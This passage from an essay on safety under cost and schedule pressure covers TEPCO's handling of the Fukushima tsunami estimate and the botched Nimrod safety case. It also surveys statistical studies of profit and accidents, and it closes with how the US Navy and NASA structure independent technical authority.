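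In 2002 a government earthquake research body warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast, including the stretch off Fukushima, where historical records showed none. TEPCO had designed the plant for a tsunami of 5.7 metres, and the four oldest reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. In 2008 its engineers applied the assessment to the site and calculated a tsunami height of up to 15.7 metres. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) gives the height as 15.6 metres.

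The engineers took the figure to Sakae Muto, a senior manager in the nuclear division. A sea wall would have cost tens of billions of yen and taken about four years to build. In July 2008 Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study how TEPCO should estimate tsunamis, and to wait for the results before starting on new defences. The society had not finished by March 2011. TEPCO gave its estimate to the nuclear regulator four days before the earthquake.

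Careful organisations often commission studies, and there was a real scientific disagreement to settle. But the plant kept running on the old design height of 5.7 metres while the study continued. TEPCO needed no new proof to keep using that figure, while anyone who believed the higher estimate had to wait for the society to confirm it. This let Muto put off acting on the estimate without rejecting it.

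Japan's parliament set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), whose 2012 report described the accident as "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The commission thought that a well-run company acts on a danger it cannot rule out, even before scientists agree on the details. TEPCO had instead lobbied regulators and put forward competing studies. As nuclear power became less profitable, its managers had focused on cutting costs while still promising to put safety first. They also feared that admitting a new hazard would interrupt the plant's operation and weaken the company in lawsuits. The International House of Japan's ten-year review of the accident (2026) quotes the commission's phrase "distortion of risk management" and an American scientific panel's 2014 conclusion that the lack of a strong safety culture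 was an important contributing factor.

The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also blamed habits he saw as typical of Japan, such as reluctance to question authority, and suggested that other Japanese people in the same positions might have done no better. If he was right, it is hard to hold anyone responsible, which is close to Silbey's objection to explaining accidents by culture. Japan's courts spent the next decade considering whether particular executives were to blame.

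| Date | Court | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court | Criminal | Acquitted three former executives |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Shareholders' suit | Ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.32 trillion yen |
| January 2023 | Tokyo High Court | Criminal | Upheld the acquittals |
| March 2025 | Supreme Court | Criminal | Upheld the acquittals of the two surviving defendants |
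| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | Shareholders' suit | Overturned the 2022 order |

The criminal case concerned the deaths of 44 people, mostly sick or elderly residents forced to evacuate (World Nuclear News, *Court clears three former Tepco executives*). Lawyers appointed to act as prosecutors brought the charges in 2016 (The Japan Times, 2025). They had to prove that the executives could have foreseen the disaster, but the judges at all three levels decided that the executives could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size.

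Fortune (2022) reported that the judge who ordered the payment in the shareholders' suit in 2022 found that the executives had failed to prepare properly for a tsunami. He considered the 2002 assessment reliable enough to act on, and thought that making key buildings watertight could have prevented the accident. AFP, in *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025), described the award as probably the largest in a Japanese civil case. The High Court overturned it, finding that the long-term forecasts were not "pressing data" that called for immediate measures, according to an Associated Press story carried by MarketBeat (2025). IMPO, in *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*, reported the objection of Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, that on this reasoning nobody could ever be liable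 for neglecting earthquakes or tsunamis, since scientists still cannot predict them. The shareholders said they would appeal.

The courts were right that some of the case against TEPCO relies on hindsight. The 2011 earthquake was much larger than the one TEPCO's engineers had assumed in 2008. Their calculation also put the highest water at the southern end of the site, while the real wave came over the whole eastern front, so a wall built to match the calculation might not have kept it out. The Supreme Court relied on this point in June 2022, when it rejected evacuees' claims that the state should have made TEPCO build defences. TEPCO's own *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) treated the 2008 figure as a trial calculation that was not based on an agreed earthquake model.

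TEPCO could have known before the accident what a flood would do. Greenpeace, which campaigns against nuclear power, says in *Lessons from Fukushima* that a government-backed safety organisation had warned, in reports public since 2008, that a 15-metre tsunami overtopping a 13-metre breakwater could knock out every power source at a plant with similar reactors. It adds that in 2007 a TEPCO team estimated a 10 per cent chance of a tsunami of 6 metres or more within 50 years, or about 1 in 500 a year. A 6-metre wave would have been higher than the plant was designed to withstand, but lower than the ground under the reactors.

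So the disagreement in 2008 was about how likely a higher wave was, since its consequences were already clear. TEPCO could have made doors watertight or put spare batteries and generators on higher ground without knowing the exact height of the wave. These measures were cheap compared with a sea wall and would have been useful even if the society had eventually judged the estimate too high. The acquittals show that the executives committed no crime by waiting, but not that they had a good reason to do nothing in the meantime.

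The evidence about money is also less direct at Fukushima than at Davis-Besse, where FirstEnergy openly presented its costs to the regulator. The Fukushima evidence is mainly the price of the wall and the commission's description of a company preoccupied with cutting costs.

### Nimrod: a safety review finished on paper

FirstEnergy and TEPCO postponed work that might have revealed the danger or limited its effects. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod fleet received a safety review, but the reviewers did it so badly that they missed the danger.

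The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft that the RAF had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan a few minutes after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Investigators concluded that fuel had got into a bay beside a fuel tank and ignited on a pipe carrying very hot air from the engines. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to find out why nobody had dealt with the danger, and published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in October 2009.

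Haddon-Cave traced part of the problem to a 1998 defence review. In the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* he describes how the Ministry of Defence told the organisation that supported the RAF's aircraft to cut its costs by 20 per cent in about five years. The ministry also reorganised it repeatedly, and from 2002 planned to cut its staff by 20 to 40 per cent. The ministry abolished the post of RAF Chief Engineer and removed a layer of senior officers responsible for airworthiness (whether aircraft were safe to fly). George Baber, who led the Nimrod project team, told Haddon-Cave that he had felt "abandoned" when this layer above him disappeared. A former senior officer recalled that the RAF had once expected its people to put airworthiness first, but that by 2004 anyone who wanted promotion had to master the budget instead.

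In July 1998 a team reviewing the Nimrod fleet warned the ministry of low staffing, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. Its concerns were dismissed in the record of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Over the next eight years the work increased, because the Nimrods were needed for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and their replacement was late.

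During this period the ministry also asked for a Nimrod safety case. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It should put the burden of proof on the people who want to operate the system. Some AI developers have since borrowed the idea. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, the British military had introduced the requirement only in 2002. The Nimrod project team gave most of the work to BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* puts the cost of that work at £400,000. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

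BAE's engineers had to list everything on the aircraft that could cause an accident, explain what prevented it, and rate the remaining risk. Once they had done this for a hazard, they could close it. According to the Review's summary, reproduced by Parallel Project Training in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, they ran short of time before a handover meeting at the end of August 2004 and rushed the work. They left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open", meaning unresolved, and 30 per cent "Unclassified", meaning without a risk rating. For many, they wrote only that someone should do "further work". Some hazards were both open and unclassified, including H73, a fire in the bay where XV230's fire later started.

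At the meeting, BAE let the project team and QinetiQ believe it had finished the work, and did not tell them how many hazards were unresolved. Haddon-Cave found that this omission was deliberate. Neither the project team nor QinetiQ checked the reports properly, and both accepted the work. The project team then dealt with the unresolved hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought the incident should have been a "wake up call" about the ducts, but the team completed the safety case in 2005 without reconsidering the fire risk.

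He found that almost everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over thirty years. The safety case therefore became a "tickbox" exercise to document what they already believed. This reversed the burden of proof without anyone arguing for it. An open hazard should have meant that nobody had yet shown the aircraft to be safe in that respect. People who took its safety for granted saw only an incomplete form, and with a deadline approaching, the quickest way to complete it was to fill in the missing rating.

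At the 2008 inquest into the deaths, Baber told the coroner that the team would not have passed the aircraft as safe to fly if they had known then what they knew now, according to a BBC report copied in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. His claim has some merit, because the hot pipes and refuelling equipment had come together in stages up to the 1980s, and for about two decades no engineer or inspector had pointed out that leaking fuel could reach the pipes. But the ministry had commissioned the safety case to find such dangers, and BAE's engineers had identified the possibility of a fire in that bay. It was also clear at the time that 40 per cent of the hazards were unresolved. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

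When the report came out, BAE Systems (2009) accepted full responsibility for its failings and apologised. The defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told MPs that the ministry and the RAF had let safety suffer in the pursuit of savings (BBC News, *Nimrod review reveals 'failures'*).

It is less certain how far the savings caused the failure. Haddon-Cave called the cuts and reorganisations a significant cause because they distracted Baber and his colleagues, but he did not think they excused anyone. A critic whose website hosts *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings* argues that Haddon-Cave blamed the wrong people. The critic says the 20 per cent target had little or no effect on airworthiness, and that the real damage came from three successive 28 per cent cuts to the airworthiness budget from 1991, under officers whom Haddon-Cave praised. Together, these cuts would have left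 37 per cent of the original budget. If the critic is right, the ministry had been short of money for safety for much longer than the Review suggests, but this does not explain why BAE's engineers rushed the work or concealed how much of it was unfinished.

In a 2017 speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave criticised military safety cases in general for a culture of "paper safety", in which companies produced long, obscure documents that assumed from the start that the system was safe. Contractors often wrote them with little help from the people who operated the equipment, and auditors checked that the contractors had followed the process. Haddon-Cave wanted organisations to write shorter "Risk Cases" themselves instead, concentrating on what could go wrong. The military's manual on air system safety cases, *MASSC*, now uses the Nimrod safety case to teach staff what to avoid. The officers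 who accepted the Nimrod safety case could have found the open hazards in it, despite its length, if they had read it.

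## What statistics and experiments show about pressure and safety

The inquiries into Challenger, Davis-Besse, Fukushima and Nimrod all found deadline or budget pressure in the lead-up to the failure. These findings alone don't show that pressure causes such failures, because almost every large project has a deadline and a limited budget, including the great majority that end safely and that nobody investigates.

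Even if a run of inquiries finds schedule pressure behind every accident, it can prove little about whether pressure causes accidents, because pressure may be just as common on projects that have none. In an invented example, 80 of 100 projects are under heavy pressure, pressure makes no difference to safety, and five accidents happen. Each accident has an 80 per cent chance of happening on a pressured project, so the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Investigators would then find pressure in every case, although it had caused none of the accidents.

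Now suppose that pressure doubles the risk. The pressured projects then carry 160 of every 180 units of risk, or 89 per cent, and the chance that all five accidents fall on them rises to about 55 per cent. That is only 1.7 times the chance if pressure is harmless. Stronger evidence requires counting the pressured projects that went well, just as the people on the Challenger call needed to count the flights with undamaged O-rings.

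Investigators also know the outcome. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and told different groups different endings. People thought an ending more likely if they had been told it happened, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. Similarly, an engineer's warning memo stands out after an accident, but the manager who received it may have had dozens like it.

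### Profits, targets and injuries

Economists have tried to avoid these problems by comparing many companies, including those that had no accidents. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She related each airline's accidents, meaning events that killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged an aircraft, to its operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax. She used the previous year's margin because an accident is expensive and would lower the margin for the year in which it happened.

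Her model treats accidents as rare random events whose rate depends on the airline's circumstances:

expected accidents = departures × exp(*a* + *b* × last year's margin + other factors)

The other factors include the year, the average length of flights, the airline's experience and whether it flew in Alaska. She estimated *b* at −0.97. A margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was therefore associated with an accident rate about 7.4 per cent lower. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

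The estimate is less than two standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. That comparison matters because managers who are good at both making money and avoiding accidents could explain why one airline is safer than another, but not why the same airline has more accidents after a bad financial year.

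The effect depended heavily on size. The table shows Rose's estimates converted into the change that goes with a margin one percentage point higher. The ranges cover the different versions of her model.

| Size of airline | Accidents, 1957–86 | Reported incidents, 1981–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.0 to 2.8% fewer | 4 to 8% fewer |
| Medium | 0.4 to 1.8% fewer | 1.9 to 2.7% fewer |
| Large | No clear effect | 0.7 to 1.4% more |

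Incidents are hazardous events that stop short of an accident. They are much more common than accidents, so estimates based on them are more precise, but airlines decide what to report, and a careful airline may report more. Rose suggested that the largest airlines may have been less short of cash, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, may have watched them more closely.

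A later study of airlines found a more complicated pattern. Peter Madsen, of Brigham Young University, compared the profits of 133 American airlines with their profit goals from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its goal. Each 10 per cent further from the goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7 per cent lower likelihood of an accident. Madsen did not think anyone consciously decided to cut safety spending to hit a target.

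Rose's results imply that an airline doing very badly should be more dangerous, while Madsen's imply that it should be safer. The two studies cover different periods and airlines, and they also model profit differently. Rose's model assumed that the effect of profit always runs in the same direction, so it could not have shown risk peaking at middling levels of profit. Madsen's pattern makes sense if managers are most tempted to save on maintenance or training when a small saving would be enough to reach their profit target, since a manager who is certain to miss the target gains little by cutting corners.

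The same pattern appears in data on ordinary workplaces. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examines listed American companies and the profit forecasts that stock analysts publish for them. Share prices can fall sharply when a company misses its forecast by as little as a cent, so managers have a strong reason to avoid even a small shortfall. The study matches company accounts with injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator. Its sample, as reprinted by Metroforensics (2017), covers 868 companies from 2002 to 2011, with 35,350 yearly records from individual shops, factories and other sites.

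About one worker in 24 was injured in companies that met or just beat financial forecasts, compared with one in 27 in companies that missed them or beat them comfortably, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. The injury rate was about 12 per cent higher in the first group, and still 5 to 15 per cent higher after the researchers allowed for other differences between companies.

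*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) also examines how earnings forecasts might lead to injuries. It reports that injuries at these companies rose with cuts in discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and with output per worker, which it interprets as a sign that people were working faster or longer. The link between forecasts and injuries was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and in companies with large government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

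These are associations, and companies that just reach a forecast may be unusual in ways that the control variables don't capture. The sample also left out regulated industries, where a single failure can kill many people. Attention from investors and analysts seems to help safety, even if an analyst forecast makes a particular quarter more dangerous. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that companies with more analysts following them have fewer injuries, especially where internal oversight is weak and few workers belong to unions. Managers also discussed safety more often on earnings calls when more analysts took part.

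### When owners profit from avoiding accidents

If financial pressure makes companies careless, exposing a whole industry to competition should make it more dangerous. The evidence for airlines is mixed. Rose found no rise in accident risk after the United States stopped regulating fares and routes in 1978. *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* (Raghavan and Rhoades, 2005) used more years of data and found that accidents per departure had been increasing since deregulation.

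From the late 1990s many American states opened their electricity markets, and utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that had to compete on price. The other half stayed with utilities whose regulators let them recover their costs. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) measured how safety changed at the reactors that were sold and subtracted the change at the others over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the effects of anything that changed safety across the whole industry, such as new technology or stricter inspection.

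She found that safety had, if anything, improved at the reactors with new owners. They had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions, less radiation exposure among workers and fewer "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that signal a malfunction. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. The reactors also produced more electricity. An earlier study by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had put the increase at 10 percentage points.

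Hausman (2014) attributed the result to the cost of shutdowns. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so in a competitive market the owner loses a large profit every day the reactor is unexpectedly shut down. Utilities that could pass their costs on to customers had less to lose from shutdowns. On this account, the profit motive protects safety whenever faults lead to shutdowns.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of initiating events after correcting what they considered errors in the data and method. They found a much smaller improvement, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or stopped before 2008. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, replied to their criticisms. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, they removed most of the evidence that the sales made reactors safer but found none that the sales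 made them more dangerous.

Hausman was cautious about this conclusion because she could not observe the risk of a catastrophe. She measured common events that presumably rise and fall with it. If a reactor had a disastrous accident once in 10,000 years, a fleet of 100 reactors would average one accident per century, so comparing owners over a decade could not reveal that one group's risk had doubled.

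She also thought the result depended on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant, and that it might not hold for a plant near the end of its life, whose owner has few future profits to protect. Davis-Besse points to another limit, because its owner wanted to avoid a shutdown that was needed for an inspection. An incentive to keep a reactor running encourages its owner to fix faults that would force a shutdown, but it also discourages the owner from shutting down to look for faults that might not interrupt operation.

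### Decisions made against a deadline

Profit is only a rough stand-in for schedule pressure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may be sold, provides a more direct test because it has target dates for finishing each review. A 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that 14 per cent of drugs approved shortly before the deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of other approved drugs. A severe problem meant that the drug left the market or had to carry a "black box" warning, the strongest kind.

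The FDA said it could not reproduce these figures. One of its officials, Douglas Throckmorton, also pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five warnings, said the FDA had missed many more, and released his data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15 per cent of 88 drugs near the deadline and 5 per cent of 226 others.

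Those percentages come to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. With so few cases, four or five missed warnings were enough to lower the ratio from nearly 5:1 to 3:1. Even so, chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than one time in a hundred. The two sides also seem to have counted different things, since 88 out of 314 is 28 per cent, not a "vast majority".

A bigger worry than chance is that reviewers take longer over drugs they have doubts about, so difficult drugs may pile up near the deadline and cause more trouble later, however carefully the FDA reviews them. When Carpenter and other colleagues published a larger analysis in 2012, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected in *Time Enough for Safety* that it left out obvious factors of this kind and still contained errors. The drug data are consistent with hurried reviewers missing dangers, but they do not rule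 out the simpler explanation that difficult drugs take longer to review.

An experiment can isolate the effect of time pressure because the experimenter decides who has to hurry. In *Time Pressure* (2014), a software engineering study by Mika Mäntylä and colleagues, 54 participants reviewed requirements and wrote test cases, sometimes with a tight time limit. People worked more efficiently under the limit, and the researchers found no significant drop in the quality of the results. They thought that moderate pressure for short periods could be useful for straightforward, well-structured tasks. Judging whether an O-ring will seal in the cold is a different kind of task, and nobody in the experiment faced an angry customer. Still, the result gives reason not to assume that every deadline makes engineers worse at their work.

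### What people learn from a near miss

Researchers have learned more from experiments about a slower effect, which Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested part of it in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They defined a near miss as an event that could easily have ended in failure but, through luck, did not.

In one experiment, students, NASA employees and contractors rated the manager of a space mission. Everyone read about the same decisions, but some were told that the mission had succeeded, some that luck had saved it from failure, and some that it had failed. Their ratings depended on the result. The manager whose mission was saved by luck got ratings similar to those of the successful manager, and much better than those of the one whose mission failed.

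Dillon and Tinsley gave some people information about earlier near misses before asking them to choose between a safer and a riskier option. Those people chose the riskier option more often than people without the information, and felt that the risk was lower.

Surviving a hazard is usually weak evidence about how dangerous it is, so it justifies only a little reassurance. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that a fault destroys one flight in 10 or one in 100. The average risk is 5.5 per cent per flight. After five safe flights, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence) cuts the chance that the fault is the more dangerous kind from 50 to 38 per cent, and the average risk to about 4.4 per cent. This justifies a much smaller drop in concern than the one among shuttle managers before the Challenger accident.

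How people describe a near miss can reverse its effect. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin used scenarios about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Organisations could therefore try the inexpensive step of recording how close each event came to disaster as well as how it ended. However, the participants made hypothetical choices and would not have suffered from bad ones. The experiments show that the bias exists, including among people who work on spacecraft, but not how strong it is in an office where someone has years of data on the fault.

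### Whether culture surveys predict anything

If safety culture protects an organisation from pressure, organisations that score well on it should perform better. Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes tested this in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations* (2014). They surveyed staff at nearly every American nuclear site and compared the answers with measures of each site's performance in the same year and afterwards. Sites with better scores tended to do better on several of these measures in both periods.

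The study covers almost the whole industry, so it avoids the selection problem of inquiries. But there were only about 65 sites, and good performance may produce good scores. After a bad year, with regulators on site and repairs everywhere, staff are likely to say that their plant's culture is poor. Jeremy Beus and colleagues pooled the results of many earlier studies in *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010). They found that, across many kinds of workplace, past injuries predicted an organisation's score better than the score predicted future injuries. They also found that some questionnaires exaggerated the link between scores and injuries because they included questions that had little to do with safety climate.

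A low score is therefore worth investigating, but a high score may mean only that nothing has gone wrong recently, which was also true of the Nimrod fleet for most of its thirty years.

### How far the comparisons go

Together, the studies make it reasonable to believe that pressure does some harm, and that the inquiries were not simply finding something present in every organisation. For common injuries and accidents the effect is modest, generally around a tenth, and it is strongest when a target is close enough to reach. The size of the effect on rare disasters is unknown. It could be larger if Rasmussen was right that the same pressure weakens several layers of defence at once, because the small increases in each layer's chance of failure would multiply. If three independent layers each become 10 per cent more likely to fail, the chance that all three fail rises by 33 per cent (1.1³ =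 1.33).

The differences between companies are more useful than the average. Injuries rose less at companies that had unions, faced higher compensation costs or risked losing government contracts. Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the large airlines, which the FAA may have supervised more closely, and a regulator could close the reactors Hausman studied. In each case somebody outside management could penalise a safety lapse immediately, so managers did not have to weigh a certain deadline against a remote accident. These protections were not randomly assigned, and companies that have them differ in other ways. Still, the pattern suggests that the people who judge safety need power that the programme cannot take away, as well as good intentions. These studies did not measure what happens when an organisation gives that power to its own engineers.

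## Technical authority outside the programme: NASA and the US Navy

The US Navy gave its own engineers this kind of power, called technical authority, after a submarine sank in 1963. NASA tried to follow its example after the space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry in 2003. NASA's version was severely tested in 2024, when engineers and managers argued for weeks over whether two astronauts could come home safely in a Boeing capsule with failed thrusters.

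### How the arrangement works

In an ordinary project, the programme manager controls the technical requirements along with the budget and the launch date. One requirement might be that a spacecraft can still leave orbit after any two failures in its propulsion system. If engineers find late in the project that it can survive only one failure, the manager can either spend a year on a redesign or waive the requirement the same day.

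Under a technical authority, the programme manager cannot grant the waiver. The manager has to ask the authority for it and explain why surviving one failure is enough. The manager still decides how to spend the programme's money, and may prefer a redesign, a backup procedure or a shorter mission, but can choose only among options that the authority accepts. The authority grants no waiver without a good argument, so the burden of proof stays with the people who want to fly.

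For a technical authority outside the programme to work, its engineers need their own budget and a chain of command separate from the programme's. When an engineer and a programme manager cannot agree, each takes the dispute to a superior. The two chains must meet at some level, usually at the head of the organisation, who is responsible for both safety and the schedule. The arrangement moves the conflict to someone more senior, who may handle it better, but does not remove it.

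NASA's rules for human spaceflight require three parties to approve any remaining risk. The technical authority must agree that the risk is acceptable, the people exposed to it or their representatives must consent, and the programme manager, who remains responsible for the decision, must formally accept it.

### Two Navy programmes

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a test dive off New England, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably burst and flooded the engine room. Within months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme to keep water out of its submarines and ensure that a flooding submarine can return to the surface.

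SUBSAFE can be strict because its scope is narrow. For every part it covers, the shipyard must hold "objective quality evidence", meaning a recorded measurement, test or observation that someone else can verify. A missing record counts against the submarine even if the part is probably sound. Three groups share responsibility. A programme manager controls the money and the schedule, a technical authority decides which designs and repairs are acceptable, and a separate safety office audits the work.

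The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men, and none that had a SUBSAFE certificate. Scorpion had no certificate because the Navy had put off part of the work to get her back to sea sooner. Investigators still disagree about why she sank, so nobody can say whether the work would have saved her. Submarines also improved in other ways after 1963, so SUBSAFE does not account for all of the drop in losses.

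The system depends on people reporting test results honestly. For about three decades a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, faked the results of strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls, until a colleague noticed in 2017. She suggested to investigators that she had passed some failed samples because she thought it was stupid to test the steel at −100°F. In effect, and without the Navy's knowledge, she was granting waivers that only its technical authority could grant.

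Naval Reactors, the second programme, is responsible for every reactor on the Navy's ships from design to disposal. Admiral Hyman Rickover built it up from the late 1940s and ran it until 1982. Its director now serves for eight years, twice as long as the head of the Navy, and reports to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. Unlike SUBSAFE, Naval Reactors does not separate the programme from the technical authority, because the same office develops the reactors and approves them, but it is independent of the rest of the Navy, which wants the ships at sea.

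### What the Columbia Board recommended

Columbia and its crew of seven were lost because foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing at launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, led by retired admiral Harold Gehman, found a safety culture "straining to hold together the vestiges of a once robust systems safety program". The Board had expected to find that NASA had replaced the "silent safety" system of 1986 with a vigorous one.

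Safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their resources. They could do little analysis of their own, so in meetings they usually knew less than the people they were supposed to check. The programme approved its own waivers, and more than 3,000 were in force for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

The Board compared NASA with SUBSAFE, Naval Reactors and the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit company whose engineers independently check rockets for the Air Force before launch. It found that the Navy's programmes waived requirements much less readily than NASA. It also admired Naval Reactors for requiring managers to examine a matter critically themselves if nobody dissented. Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident, although it had never had a reactor accident itself.

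According to the summary that NASA reprinted when it reviewed its own response, the Board wanted a technical authority with "complete control" over requirements and waivers, though it did not design a whole new organisation. NASA headquarters would pay for the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Besides granting waivers, it would analyse hazards, check independently that each shuttle was ready for launch, and decide which events counted as anomalies. Before Challenger, the people who had to keep the shuttle flying had also decided what counted as an anomaly.

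NASA quickly answered one of these criticisms by opening the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in 2003. The centre has its own budget and brings in specialists from NASA, industry and universities to test and analyse difficult problems. Anyone at NASA can ask for its help, so people with doubts can get data that the programme has not paid for. However, the centre cannot refuse a waiver or stop a launch.

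### NASA's two versions of the authority

In 2005 NASA put its chief engineer in charge of an Independent Technical Authority. He delegated his powers to senior engineers called technical warrant holders, each responsible for a particular system or subject. They relied on "trusted agents", engineers on the projects who gave them information and did much of the detailed work.

Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, pointed out a weakness in this design. The warrant holders had separate budgets and managers, but the trusted agents worked for both the projects and the authority. An agent with too much to do could neglect either job, and only the project had a deadline. There were also signs that reform had not reached far down the agency. SpaceNews (2005) reported that Sharon Thomas, of the space station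 programme, told managers at a NASA conference that there was "no buy-in at the grassroots level".

NASA replaced this system within about two years. It now has separate authorities for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. Each runs from the administrator, who heads NASA, through a chief at headquarters and the field centres, to individual engineers, safety officers and doctors assigned to each programme.

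| | Columbia Board's proposal (2003) | NASA's first version (2005) | NASA's current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may waive technical requirements | One authority | The chief engineer, through warrant holders | The engineering, safety or medical authority, depending on the requirement |
| Who pays the authority | Headquarters | Separate budgets for warrant holders, but not for trusted agents | Budgets outside the programme |
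| Who does the analysis | The authority itself | Largely project and contractor staff | Largely project and contractor staff |

The current version spreads the authority more widely, among people who know the hardware well. It is further from the Board's proposal in that no single NASA office is responsible for refusing. In both versions, the authority has had to judge evidence that other people produced.

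### A simulation of how an authority loses its influence

NASA asked Nancy Leveson's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to find out how the 2005 authority might fail. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. On this view, Challenger was lost because the O-rings did not control the gas in the joint and NASA did not adequately control its launch decisions. Her group modelled NASA as a set of feedback loops, in which the results of one decision affect later decisions.

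The researchers began with a simple model of the shuttle programme before Columbia. In the first loop, outside pressure leads managers to launch more often, and successful launches raise expectations, which increases the pressure. In the second, engineers fix problems, people become complacent, and managers cut the safety effort. Accidents usually take years to follow, so each cut seems harmless and encourages another. When they ran the model, risk rose unnoticed in repeated cycles. They concluded that NASA should examine safety most closely when a programme seems most successful, which is when Reason expected managers to trim their margins.

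The full model had nine linked parts, which covered areas including launch rates, shuttle ageing, safety staffing, incident investigation and the authority itself. In the model, giving contractors more of the work barely changed the risk until NASA could no longer oversee and integrate what they did, after which the risk rose steeply.

The researchers tested the authority by running the model 200 times, varying its settings at random by up to 30 per cent in either direction. The authority succeeded in more than 75 per cent of the runs. In those runs its credibility rose quickly, fell somewhat as people came to think of safety as a solved problem, and then settled at a level that kept risk low for decades of simulated time.

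In the other runs the authority also began well, but it collapsed because it had too few staff, too little money or too little support from above. As it lost influence, good engineers no longer wanted to join, its work got worse, and it lost more influence. Accidents followed, and NASA put more money into safety, but by then nobody took the authority seriously enough for the money to help. Overwhelmed staff began granting large numbers of waivers so that the shuttle could keep flying.

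In the model, the number of incidents under investigation gave an earlier warning than the number of accumulated waivers, which grew quickly only once the risk was already rising fast. Staff could cope with a few more investigations by working faster, but beyond a certain point they cut corners, their fixes failed, and the same problems came back.

An invented example shows why this can happen suddenly. Suppose the staff can close ten cases a month and nine new ones arrive. If one closed case in twenty comes back because the fix did not work, they have about 9.5 cases to handle each month (9 ÷ 0.95) and keep up. If hurried work raises that share to three in twenty, they have about 10.6 (9 ÷ 0.85), so the backlog grows every month and they hurry more.

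A short list of investigations can also be misleading, because engineers may have stopped passing problems on. Dulac and colleagues therefore suggested checking it against NASA's separate database of reported problems. They thought the best early sign was whether the authority could keep recruiting the most respected engineers, since staff know which jobs carry influence.

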